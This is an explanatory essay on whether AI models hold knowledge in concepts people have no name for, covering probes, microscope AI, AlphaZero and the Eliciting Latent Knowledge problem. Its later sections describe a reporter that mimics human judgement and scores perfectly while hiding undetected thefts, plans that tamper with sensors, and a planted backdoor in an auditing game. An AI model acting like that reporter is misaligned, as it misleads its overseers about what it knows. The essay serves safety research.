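# Concepts without human names as an obstacle to discovering what AI models know

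## What it means to discover knowledge inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models work internally. Researchers mostly pursue it to make models safer or easier to control, but some also hope to learn about the world from it. A model that predicts something better than any tool people have designed has probably picked up regularities in its data that nobody has written down. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives protein folding as an example. AI systems predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided, so the systems may encode something about proteins that biologists do not yet know.

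Anyone who searches a model for such knowledge needs some idea of what to look for, and most of those ideas come from existing vocabulary. But the most valuable knowledge may rest on concepts that people have no word for. How serious this obstacle is depends partly on what a concept is and how researchers look for one.

### Activations, concepts and representation

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Training adjusts the numbers that define these operations, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit its data. Developers design the training process, but they do not choose the steps the trained network performs and almost never understand them. When the network receives an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called activations. The parameters stay fixed after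 training, while the activations change with every input. If a network distinguishes photographs of birds from other photographs, its activations must differ somewhere between the two.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that taught itself to play without human games. "Knowledge" means that the concept helps with some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify beaks in birds. A concept is reusable because it groups many situations together, and the definition does not require it to have a name.

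An ontology is the set of basic concepts that a person or a model uses to represent the world. A carpenter's ontology contains tables and chairs, a physicist's contains atoms, and both can describe the same room. Moving between two ontologies can be hard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), identifies learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

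Researchers disagree about when a network "represents" a concept. On the loosest view, it does so whenever its activations carry information about the concept. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish carrying information from three further properties. The information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. Information can have some of these properties and lack others. The signal leaving the retina contains the information that identifies an object in view, but that information is hard to read without much further processing. A rat's brain could encode the texture of a maze's walls in a very readable form, even though the texture has no bearing on where the food is.

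Information alone is too weak a standard for knowledge. The raw pixels of a photograph contain all the information about the birds in it that a network could extract, but nobody would say that the pixels contain knowledge of birds. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard: the activations must correlate with the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces these criteria to a 2023 paper by Harding but disputes the last one, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and so does not belong in a test for representation. This dispute leaves the second criterion largely intact, but the most common search tool does not check whether the model uses the information.

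### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept they have chosen beforehand. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the middle layers of a network contribute.

Suppose the concept is "this text mentions a bird". The researcher collects texts, some that mention birds and some that do not, and labels each one. The researcher then runs every text through the model, leaving the model unchanged, and records the activations at some layer as a vector z. The probe consists of a second vector w of the same length, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, w·z. With three activations z = (2, 0, 1) and weights w = (1, −3, 0.5), the score is 2 + 0 + 0.5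 = 2.5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the concept as present. Training starts from arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts w and the threshold so that the classifications match the labels as often as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on labelled texts not used in training. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) applies this method to every layer of a language model to see where a concept may appear.

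Each activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each activation in the layer, and the probe divides that space with a flat boundary. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. When the probe works well, researchers commonly interpret w as the concept's "direction" in the model, as *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) does.

A probe's high accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control, devised by Hewitt and Liang, that trains a new probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real one. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels has mostly memorised its examples. Linear probes tend to pass this check while more complex ones tend to fail it, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

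A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model then predicted words. Removing some properties that probes had detected with high accuracy had little effect. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a probe's result is only a hypothesis about what the model uses, and that researchers must test it by intervening on the activations.

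The first step of the recipe, labelling examples, is an obstacle to discovery because nobody can label examples of a concept they have not thought of. Without labels, training has no target, and the method gives no reason to prefer one direction w over the countless others in the same space. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probing therefore identifies only concepts that researchers were already looking for. Belinkov adds that the range of concepts is narrower still in practice, because researchers rely on existing labelled datasets, which are often in English and cover a limited set of properties. He notes one isolated attempt to loosen this restriction, in which Michael, Botha and Tenney had an algorithm form its own clusters while it learned to predict a given property. Some clusters matched known categories such as personhood, and others were categories that common datasets do not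 usually label.

### Microscope AI

The idea of learning from a model's internals has been called microscope AI since at least 2019. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which gives his own interpretation of the beliefs of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. On this account, much of AI safety research assumes that developers will build agents, meaning systems that act in the world. With microscope AI, developers would instead train a model only to predict data, inspect its internals to find out what it had learned, and leave people (or some automated process) to act on the findings.

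Google Translate shows the difference between this and an ordinary useful tool. Someone who pastes in a sentence gets a translation but learns almost nothing about either language, even though the system must have absorbed a great deal about grammar, idiom and meaning to translate well. The microscope version would be an interface for reading that linguistic knowledge, and its value would come from the knowledge rather than the translations. A linguist might use it to find a regularity that no grammar book records.

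Olah did not think this was the most likely way for interpretability to help. Hubinger reports that he expected agents to outcompete microscopes, and expected models beyond human level to move towards concepts alien to people. Researchers have since applied the term to more modest projects. Sharkey and colleagues use it for any attempt to train a network on a dataset and then learn from its internals. Their examples include a study that used a network trained on defendants' mugshots to show how facial features affect judges' decisions, and another that found previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells. They add that most scientists cannot yet do such work because it requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself.

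### Confirmation and discovery

A linguist using only probes could test a model only for grammatical rules she already suspected. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for known human chess concepts inside the program and found many strong correspondences, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. This is a striking result about AlphaZero, but it confirmed an expected structure, using concepts chess players already had. Discovery-oriented interpretability aims to find knowledge or structure that the analyst did not specify in advance.

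Some neurons in InceptionV1, an image recognition network, detect curves. This was unsurprising, since biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less expected group of fifteen neurons, which researchers found while systematically studying the network's early layers. These neurons respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as when a hummingbird's feathers are in sharp focus against a blurred background. By following the connections to the next layer, the researchers worked out that the network uses these neurons mainly to detect the boundaries of objects. They then found similar neurons in several other networks.

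Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish confirmation, which takes a concept as input, from discovery, which produces one as output. Sparse autoencoders are one tool for discovery; they rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, without anyone choosing the features. Confirmation and discovery still depend on each other. Once the InceptionV1 researchers had a description of the odd neurons, they generated artificial images with fine patterns on one side and coarse ones on the other, rotated them, and checked that the neurons responded as predicted. If a discovery can't be tested this way, it is hard to tell whether the analyst imagined the pattern.

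When researchers find a familiar concept in a model, they can miss something new. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers like to find human concepts in models and so accept loose matches. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the concept this neuron tracks differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that the familiar label makes easy to overlook.

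### Unspecified, unnamed and alien concepts

Writers on this subject speak of "unknown", "new" or "alien" concepts and often mean quite different things.

An unspecified concept is a familiar one that the analyst did not think to look for. Peng and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines. She understands what surprise is but does not know that it predicts clicks. This is what they mean by "unknown", and once a method shows her the word, she has nothing more to learn about the concept itself.

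An unnamed concept is one that people have no word for yet, whether or not it is hard to learn. Schut and colleagues found several in AlphaZero. In one position, most players would press the attack on the black king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers say such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying, and offer only a rough description involving piece manoeuvres that span the board. They taught the concepts to four top grandmasters through example positions, and the grandmasters afterwards seemed better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

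An alien concept is an unnamed concept so far from human ones that people can learn it only with great effort, if at all. No example is beyond dispute, but the usual candidate is the concept behind move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts, and nine years later Hewitt and colleagues wrote that the general concept behind it was yet to be understood. The concept may be beyond easy human reach, or it may just be that nobody has isolated it in the network and tried to teach it.

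Much of the disagreement about how serious the naming obstacle is comes from confusing these three kinds of concept. Hewitt and colleagues call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable", although the grandmasters learned them from examples. Sharkey and colleagues write of the "potentially alien cognition" of AI models shortly after describing a small network that had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, but the Fourier transform is textbook mathematics, so the concept was merely unspecified. Evidence about one kind of concept settles little about another. Finding "surprise" in headlines does not show that anyone could learn the concept behind move 37, and the possibility of alien concepts is no reason to doubt that such methods can find familiar ones.

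### Planted testbeds

Discovery is hard to score because nobody has a list of what there was to find. One remedy is a planted testbed, a model that researchers build or train to contain known content so that they can measure how well a method finds it. In the "auditing game" that Hubinger describes, one researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another must identify the change with interpretability tools alone. Such a test covers only what the designer put in, which in this game is a single change, and the network may contain other structure that the designer never thought of.

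Do models hold important knowledge in concepts that people have not named? If so, can people access it? Can planted testbeds measure whether a method has succeeded, when success would mean finding something that nobody expected?

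## The case that valuable knowledge may have no human name

Several interpretability researchers believe that models do hold important knowledge in concepts people have not named, and that probes will never find it. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A probe needs labelled examples.
2. Labels need someone who already has the concept. A person who does not know what a bird is cannot sort texts by whether they mention one.
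3. A model that outperforms people at some task may rely on concepts that nobody has.
4. Nobody can label examples of those concepts, so no list of probes will reach them, however long it grows.

Suppose a model predicts which patients will develop a disease better than any doctor can. Researchers train a probe for every risk factor in the textbooks and find that the model represents them all. If the model's advantage comes from a pattern that no textbook describes, the probes will miss it. The researchers might suspect a gap, for instance if a formula using only the known risk factors predicts worse than the model, but they would not know what to look for.

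Most of the uncertainty lies in step 3. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their AlphaZero paper, lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. A chess program could win using only ordinary concepts if it examined far more continuations than a person can, so superhuman performance is a reason to look for new concepts but does not show that any exist.

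### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers mostly find familiar concepts in models because those are what they search for. It compares the question of why they haven't found more unfamiliar ones, if models are full of them, to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of alien life in so large a universe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a wave of probing research between 2016 and 2019 that tested models for linguistic properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. A more recent method starts with a plain-language description of a character trait and finds a "persona vector", a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to that trait.

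Methods that don't need a concept in advance often still favour concepts people can name, because researchers judge these methods by whether people can sensibly label the results. Before probes became popular, researchers who inspected neurons one at a time found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. They could recognise these patterns, but a neuron that tracked something nobody had a word for would have looked like noise.

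This makes the long record of familiar findings weak evidence that models contain only familiar concepts, but it is not evidence that they contain others. Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are far more ways to divide up a network's internal states than there are short descriptions people can write. A network with ten activations, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible states, and the number of ways to sort those states into two groups has 309 digits. Almost none of these groupings could have a short description in any language.

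Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that almost none of the possible groupings matter to how the network works. They count a grouping as a representation only if it is stable and the model uses it. The mathematics therefore shows that there is room for concepts beyond human description, but it doesn't show whether training ever produces one. The examples in their paper are hypothetical, such as a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes a computer program's result.

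### Human concepts and machine concepts

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws the concepts people have and the concepts machines have as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap includes the human chess concepts that researchers found in AlphaZero. The part of H outside the overlap, written H − M, might include a human value that a model cannot express. Kim places the idea behind AlphaGo's move 37 in M − H, which contains the concepts only machines have. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that she proposed developing languages between people and AI systems to make the overlap as large as possible.

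In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) illustrates the gap with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and grows only with time. She says she would have to explain a great deal about Korean culture to convey it fully. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because they have less in common than people from different cultures, who at least all have families and want to survive.

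An English speaker can get a fair idea of *jeong* from one sentence, so understanding a concept may depend little on having a word for it. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point with colours. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but having a word for a distinction is different from being able to represent it. They are interested in a narrower region than Kim's M − H, one that excludes ideas people have not thought of but could understand if someone explained them, and includes only distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Kim's region includes both unnamed concepts and alien ones, so a chess idea that a grandmaster can learn from examples is evidence that M − H is not empty, but not that models have concepts beyond human reach.

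Kim argues that interpretability research has already suffered from treating M and H as the same. Her main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. In 2018 she and her colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network, which made its predictions meaningless, and found that the maps looked virtually the same as before. The maps evidently did not show what the network had learned. This is a serious fault in the method, but the maps could fail in this way even if the network had learned nothing unfamiliar. Kim thinks a clear, measurable goal would have exposed the problem earlier.

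She does not expect people ever to learn all of M, because it is too large and parts of it may be beyond present human intelligence. Researchers will have to choose which parts are worth the effort.

### Inventing new words

Kim also co-wrote the 2025 position paper on vocabulary, in which Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a communication problem. One of the three difficulties they describe is that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect that even concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection.

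Researchers must also choose a level of abstraction. A full record of a network's arithmetic describes its behaviour exactly, but nobody would understand the network from reading it. Saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is easy to understand but too vague to help anyone predict or control the program.

The last difficulty is confirmation bias, a tendency to accept loose matches to human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues ask why the teams that train models to be safe would not be using a model's concept of safety if researchers had really found it.

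Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines lack. A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" covers so much that it conveys very little. Words can also be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new label can also guard against confirmation bias. Calling the concept behind OpenAI's sentiment neuron "sentiment-M" would remind researchers that they do not yet know exactly what it is. Hewitt and colleagues have trained a few new words into a language model as a proof of concept, but they accept that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. People can learn only what is fairly close to what they already know.

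Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between M and H should widen once models pull ahead of people, because models will then do things that people do not yet know how to do. One objection is that the overlap between M and H expanded as models that could barely write a coherent paragraph gave way to models that write poetry and code, and that it may keep expanding until nothing lies outside it. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this expansion happened while models were catching up with people. They also point to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small and apparently meaningless changes that make a model go wrong, and which people cannot reason about.

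Neither reply is decisive. The first depends on better performance coming from new concepts, which is the uncertain step in the argument from labels. The second relies on adversarial examples, which may reveal a defect in the model rather than knowledge anyone would want. But the objection is also weak, because it extrapolates from a period when people were the standard that models had to reach. Theorems about when two agents must share concepts are a better basis for expecting convergence.

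Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe new ideas by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues agree that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They reply that long descriptions stifle communication, as would happen if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one instead of saying "house". If this is the only problem, the lack of a name makes knowledge slow to find and awkward to use, but not inaccessible.

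Pierucci and colleagues do not concede this. In their view, a model could report which inputs activate a concept, which concepts lie near it, and what changing it does, and people might still have no equivalent concept. The main factual question between the two positions is whether any model contains such a concept.

Carter's 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem* extends the worry from the inside of models to their results. AI systems doing scientific research may express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones, and Carter fears that people will be unable to use discoveries they cannot interpret. People can make some use of a discovery without fully understanding it. They have taken the diabetes drug metformin for more than 70 years, and scientists still do not fully know how it works, although Carter points out that the drug came from a long chain of human experiments.

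In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture related to Erdős's unit-distance problem. Outside mathematicians checked and analysed the argument and could follow it. This is reassuring about models' results, but an argument that people can follow may not reflect the concepts the model used to find it.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah also predicted when unfamiliar concepts would appear. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* presents the prediction as a curve showing how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. The curve starts high with simple models such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. It falls for somewhat stronger models, because they cannot fully express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. It then rises again. InceptionV1, for example, is easier to interpret than the older image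 network AlexNet. Olah expected concepts to become crisper until models reached roughly human level, and then to remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

Olah called the observations behind the curve qualitative and unsystematic, and they came from image models. A later online discussion, *Is the valley of confused abstractions real?*, suggested that language models might never leave the confused stage, because they learn only by predicting text from the internet. It also cited *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a paper whose title contradicts a simple reading of the rising part of the curve. There was even less evidence for the final fall, which was a forecast about models that nobody had yet examined.

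Olah's forecast was less bleak than the word "alien" suggests. In a comment on the post, he said he expected the later concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but increasingly hard to understand. He could only speculate about AlphaGo, but hoped that people could understand its concepts with effort. From ordinary image models, he had already learned more than he needed to know about telling dogs apart. On this account, there is no sharp line between unnamed and alien concepts, and a concept's value has to be weighed against the effort of learning it.

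Evan Hubinger, who wrote the post, thought the final fall might reflect the limits of an unaided person, and that interpretability might keep rising or at least level off if the overseer were "amplified", meaning a person working with AI assistants. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, in which the assistant is the model under study. The model would keep track of what a person knows and finds confusing, and teach its concepts step by step. In the paper's imagined example, a chess program sets a player puzzles about a new concept and answers questions as the player improves.

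Both proposals could make concepts easier to learn, but they make people depend on the assistant's honesty. Kim and colleagues say that their method may not suit a deceptive model. It is also unclear how much the person would understand under Hubinger's version. An assistant could check a model for dangerous behaviour without teaching the person any concepts, which would help with safety but do little for someone hoping to learn about the world.

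In a separate online discussion of a similar forecast, one commenter raised the more basic objection that concepts do not lie on a single scale from worse to better than human. A model could perform at human level overall with a third of its concepts cruder than people's, a third similar and a third more advanced. Image networks at the time were about as accurate as people on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, yet they made some strange mistakes, such as identifying dark, shiny stone as a sea lion.

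Another commenter answered that the networks' strange concepts were just bad ones, which worked only because ImageNet is so narrow. The first commenter then suggested comparing the networks with small children. If the networks' concepts are merely worse than adults', small children should have similarly bad ones. If children make different kinds of mistakes, there must be more than one way to be bad at recognising things, and probably more than one way to be good at it. Pierucci and colleagues attribute to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI the related view that machines can exceed people in some respects and simply differ from them in others. If this is right, a model's overall ability is a poor guide to whether people share its concepts, since a weak model may already have some that people lack and a very strong one may keep many that people share.

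*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced AI systems are unlikely to end up with alien concepts of everyday objects, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than the features people already use. The concept of a dog has hardly changed since ancient Greece, but physicists have replaced most of the Greeks' concepts of matter and motion, and an advanced AI system might well continue that process. The essay also argues that new concepts are likely in specialised activities, where people invent categories for a particular purpose, such as the pawn in chess.

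This fits the hopes for microscope AI, since scientists have more to learn about physics or disease than about recognising dogs. But the part about specialised activities needs some qualification, because AlphaZero shares some concepts with human chess players. This suggests that even in an artificial domain, a capable model may arrive at concepts people already have, along with some they don't.

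### Searching without a name

Step 2 of the argument from labels is too strong. A probe needs examples sorted into two groups, and people can often sort examples without having the concept that separates the groups.

The simplest way to search for a concept without a name is to start from a hunch. A doctor may feel that certain patients have something in common and put their files in one pile, without being able to say what it is. Kim's method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), would work on such a pile. According to AIhub, people supply examples of a concept such as "striped", and the method finds a corresponding direction in the network's activations. It requires examples but no name for the concept, so it can extend a search to concepts that somebody has only half formed, though not to concepts that nobody has.

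Researchers can also sort examples by what the model does. They collect cases where the model chose one option and rejected others, then look for a direction w that gives a higher score w·z to the activations z for the chosen option than to those for the rejected ones. Nobody has to know why the choice was good. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero this way, contrasting lines of play that the program chose with lines it rejected. Step 4 therefore holds for probes whose labels come from a human concept, but not for every deliberate search of a model.

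Contrasts have limits too. Researchers need to know where the model's choices are better than people's. This is unusually easy in chess, because games have winners and players have ratings. It is harder in medicine, where, as Kim observes, even good doctors disagree with each other. A direction that separates good choices from bad ones may also combine several concepts or reflect a trivial difference between the two sets of examples.

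A missing concept may also be detectable from its effects on known ones. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it as a planet. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes something similar in AI models, where an unrecognised concept can make known concepts relate to each other in ways that contradict their expected meanings. When the researchers added the missing concept, the relationships became consistent again. Contradictions among familiar concepts could therefore suggest where to look for an unfamiliar one.

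The concepts researchers find in a model depend partly on the tools they use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. New ways of examining a model may likewise reveal structure that people have no words for. The paper also warns against naming such structure too quickly. In topic modelling, where an algorithm sorts documents into groups by the words they contain, people readily give meaningful labels to arbitrary groups.

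## Matching a model's concepts to human ones when eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answers. This can be hard even when the relevant concept has a human name. For example, a model that predicts the world in great detail may contain nothing that obviously represents a diamond. If developers train the model to answer questions about diamonds, its answers may match what people believe rather than what it knows.

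### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. The system considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

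The video can look fine even when the diamond has been stolen. Some action sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for plans that happen to fool its sensors. They would rather elicit the predictor's latent knowledge directly.

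To make this possible, developers add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. It reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is on situations so simple that people are sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly when people cannot tell.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

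Christiano and colleagues test this plan on a simplified case in which the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables, or nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. A node might represent whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire. Given the first part of the video and the actions, the predictor works out probabilities for the remaining nodes, including those for the second part of the video. The people's net has different nodes. Real neural networks are messier, but a training method that fails in such a simple case cannot be relied on in a harder one.

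Developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while people have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then picks the matching value, regardless of what the video shows.

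Training may instead produce the human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 cases in which people can tell what happened. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly. A more capable system then takes over the vault, and the next 1,000 cases include 50 thefts that nobody could detect from the video. If the predictor has registered all 50, the direct translator reports them all. The human simulator misses every one, because a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

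| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the training cases | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Correct on the new cases | 1,000 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Hidden thefts reported | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Agreement with human judgements of the new cases | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The human simulator is still 95% accurate on the new cases, but it fails on the ones that matter, where people's judgements are wrong. Worse, the last row shows that if the developers check the reporters against people's judgements, the dishonest reporter gets a perfect score and the honest one seems to make 50 mistakes.

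The training data give no reason to prefer the direct translator, and a few wrong labels would favour the human simulator. If people had missed ten thefts among the 1,000 training cases, the human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator who marks the answers makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under that marking simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator. This second theorem shows that training methods that do not favor one equally capable model over another cannot guarantee honesty. It does not show that dishonesty is likely, and it does not rule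 out methods that examine a model's internals.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get round the problem by varying the quality of oversight during training and conditioning the model on it. The developers then ask for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. A model trained this way has to distinguish between what different evaluators would accept. But no ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the method still depends on the model generalising correctly.

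### From better labels to ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation where it would fail. One such situation is enough to reject the method, because they want one that works however training shapes the model.

The builder first tries to get better labels. One person operates the vault and tries to fool the others, and the developers base the labels on the operator's account of what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers in training, but one that simulates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses gives the right answers.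 That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that people do not understand.

The builder next proposes teaching people the physics, with AI assistants speeding up science until people understand everything in the predictor's model of the world. Even if the assistants were completely honest, this might take far too much computation. Training arrives at that model simply because it predicts well, whereas scientists have to proceed by steps they can understand. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone.

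The builder therefore skips the science and searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would adopt the changed model and use it to label the training cases. Ideally, it would improve their understanding of transistors without changing their concepts of diamonds and robbers. But the model that predicts best may have no node for "diamond". Someone who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still have no way to say whether the diamond was in the room. This is an ontology mismatch, and none of the builder's ways of improving the labels overcomes it.

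Christiano and colleagues see some hope of matching a model's concepts to human ones. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the code, along with a program that renders the simulation as video. Discovering the code through ordinary science might have taken people tens of thousands of years, but with both the code and the video, they might match the code's variables to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might be obvious once they saw it. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, and they do not have one. Researchers studying natural latents, hidden variables that two agents can translate between their models under certain conditions, are trying to establish when a match must exist.

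Another option is to make the predictor use human concepts from the start. This would make the reporter's task easier, but the predictor might perform worse, which would give developers a reason not to do it. This approach would also defeat the purpose of microscope AI, since the training would remove the unfamiliar concepts that people hoped to learn.

### Kinds of mismatch

A model may represent the world at a lower level than people do. People think in terms of solid objects and fluids, for example, while the model might track only atoms. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful as examples but do not expect a mismatch in basic physics to be the usual problem.

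A model may also work at a higher level. It might predict long-term social change using principles about how ideas spread that don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. People could derive predictions about individuals from these principles, including what those individuals would say, but the model might have no direct representation of the individuals' beliefs for a reporter to translate.

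Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones and may not even look like concepts. Their example is the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but many others remained unrecognised. They thought these models might use mostly familiar concepts that nobody had yet identified in them, but that some of the models' reasoning might also be alien and have no short explanation.

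An ontology mismatch can occur without any unnamed concepts. A predictor that tracked only atoms would use only concepts found in a physics textbook, but finding "diamond" in it could still be hard. Failure to find a human concept in a model therefore does not show that the model knows something new. Conversely, a model might represent every human concept clearly and also have unnamed ones. AlphaZero seems closer to this case.

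Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the simplified version of ELK in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model and the main challenge is to match its variables to human ones. A real predictor might also contain processes that learn or pursue goals of their own, which would make the problem harder. Their argument shows that a mismatch between the predictor's variables and human ones could defeat many training methods, but they were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved.

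### Penalising the human simulator

If better labels cannot separate the two reporters, training might still favour the direct translator by penalising complexity. This looks promising at first because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms.

The penalty can favour the human simulator because the direct translator's size depends on the predictor, while the human simulator's size depends on the person. Suppose, with invented figures, that simulating a person takes a million parameters and translating for a small predictor takes 10,000. The penalty would then favour the honest direct translator. Now suppose developers ask how many people are in a room, using predictors that represent the world first as solid objects, then as molecules, atoms and finally fields. Each change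 makes the translation longer, but simulating the person still takes a million parameters. Once translation takes more than that, the penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not realistic, but add that existing networks are already complicated enough to make translation difficult.

They have more hope for penalising computation time. The direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, while the human simulator must work through the evidence again as a person would. If the training cases are hard enough, answering honestly might be faster. Nobody has shown how to guarantee this, because imitating people on the training cases might take fairly little computation.

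Another idea uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor should represent the theft before it represents the final video, so developers could penalise a reporter for waiting until the end to answer. But a clever thief might tamper with the camera before stealing the diamond. It would then be clear that nobody watching would notice a theft, even though the theft itself was still uncertain. A reporter penalised for waiting could therefore answer "safe" immediately.

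Developers could also look for inconsistent answers. If two cases are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a human simulator will report it only there, which should look suspicious. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to answer consistently without answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight. They describe counterexamples that might arise, but do not estimate how often training would produce a human simulator.

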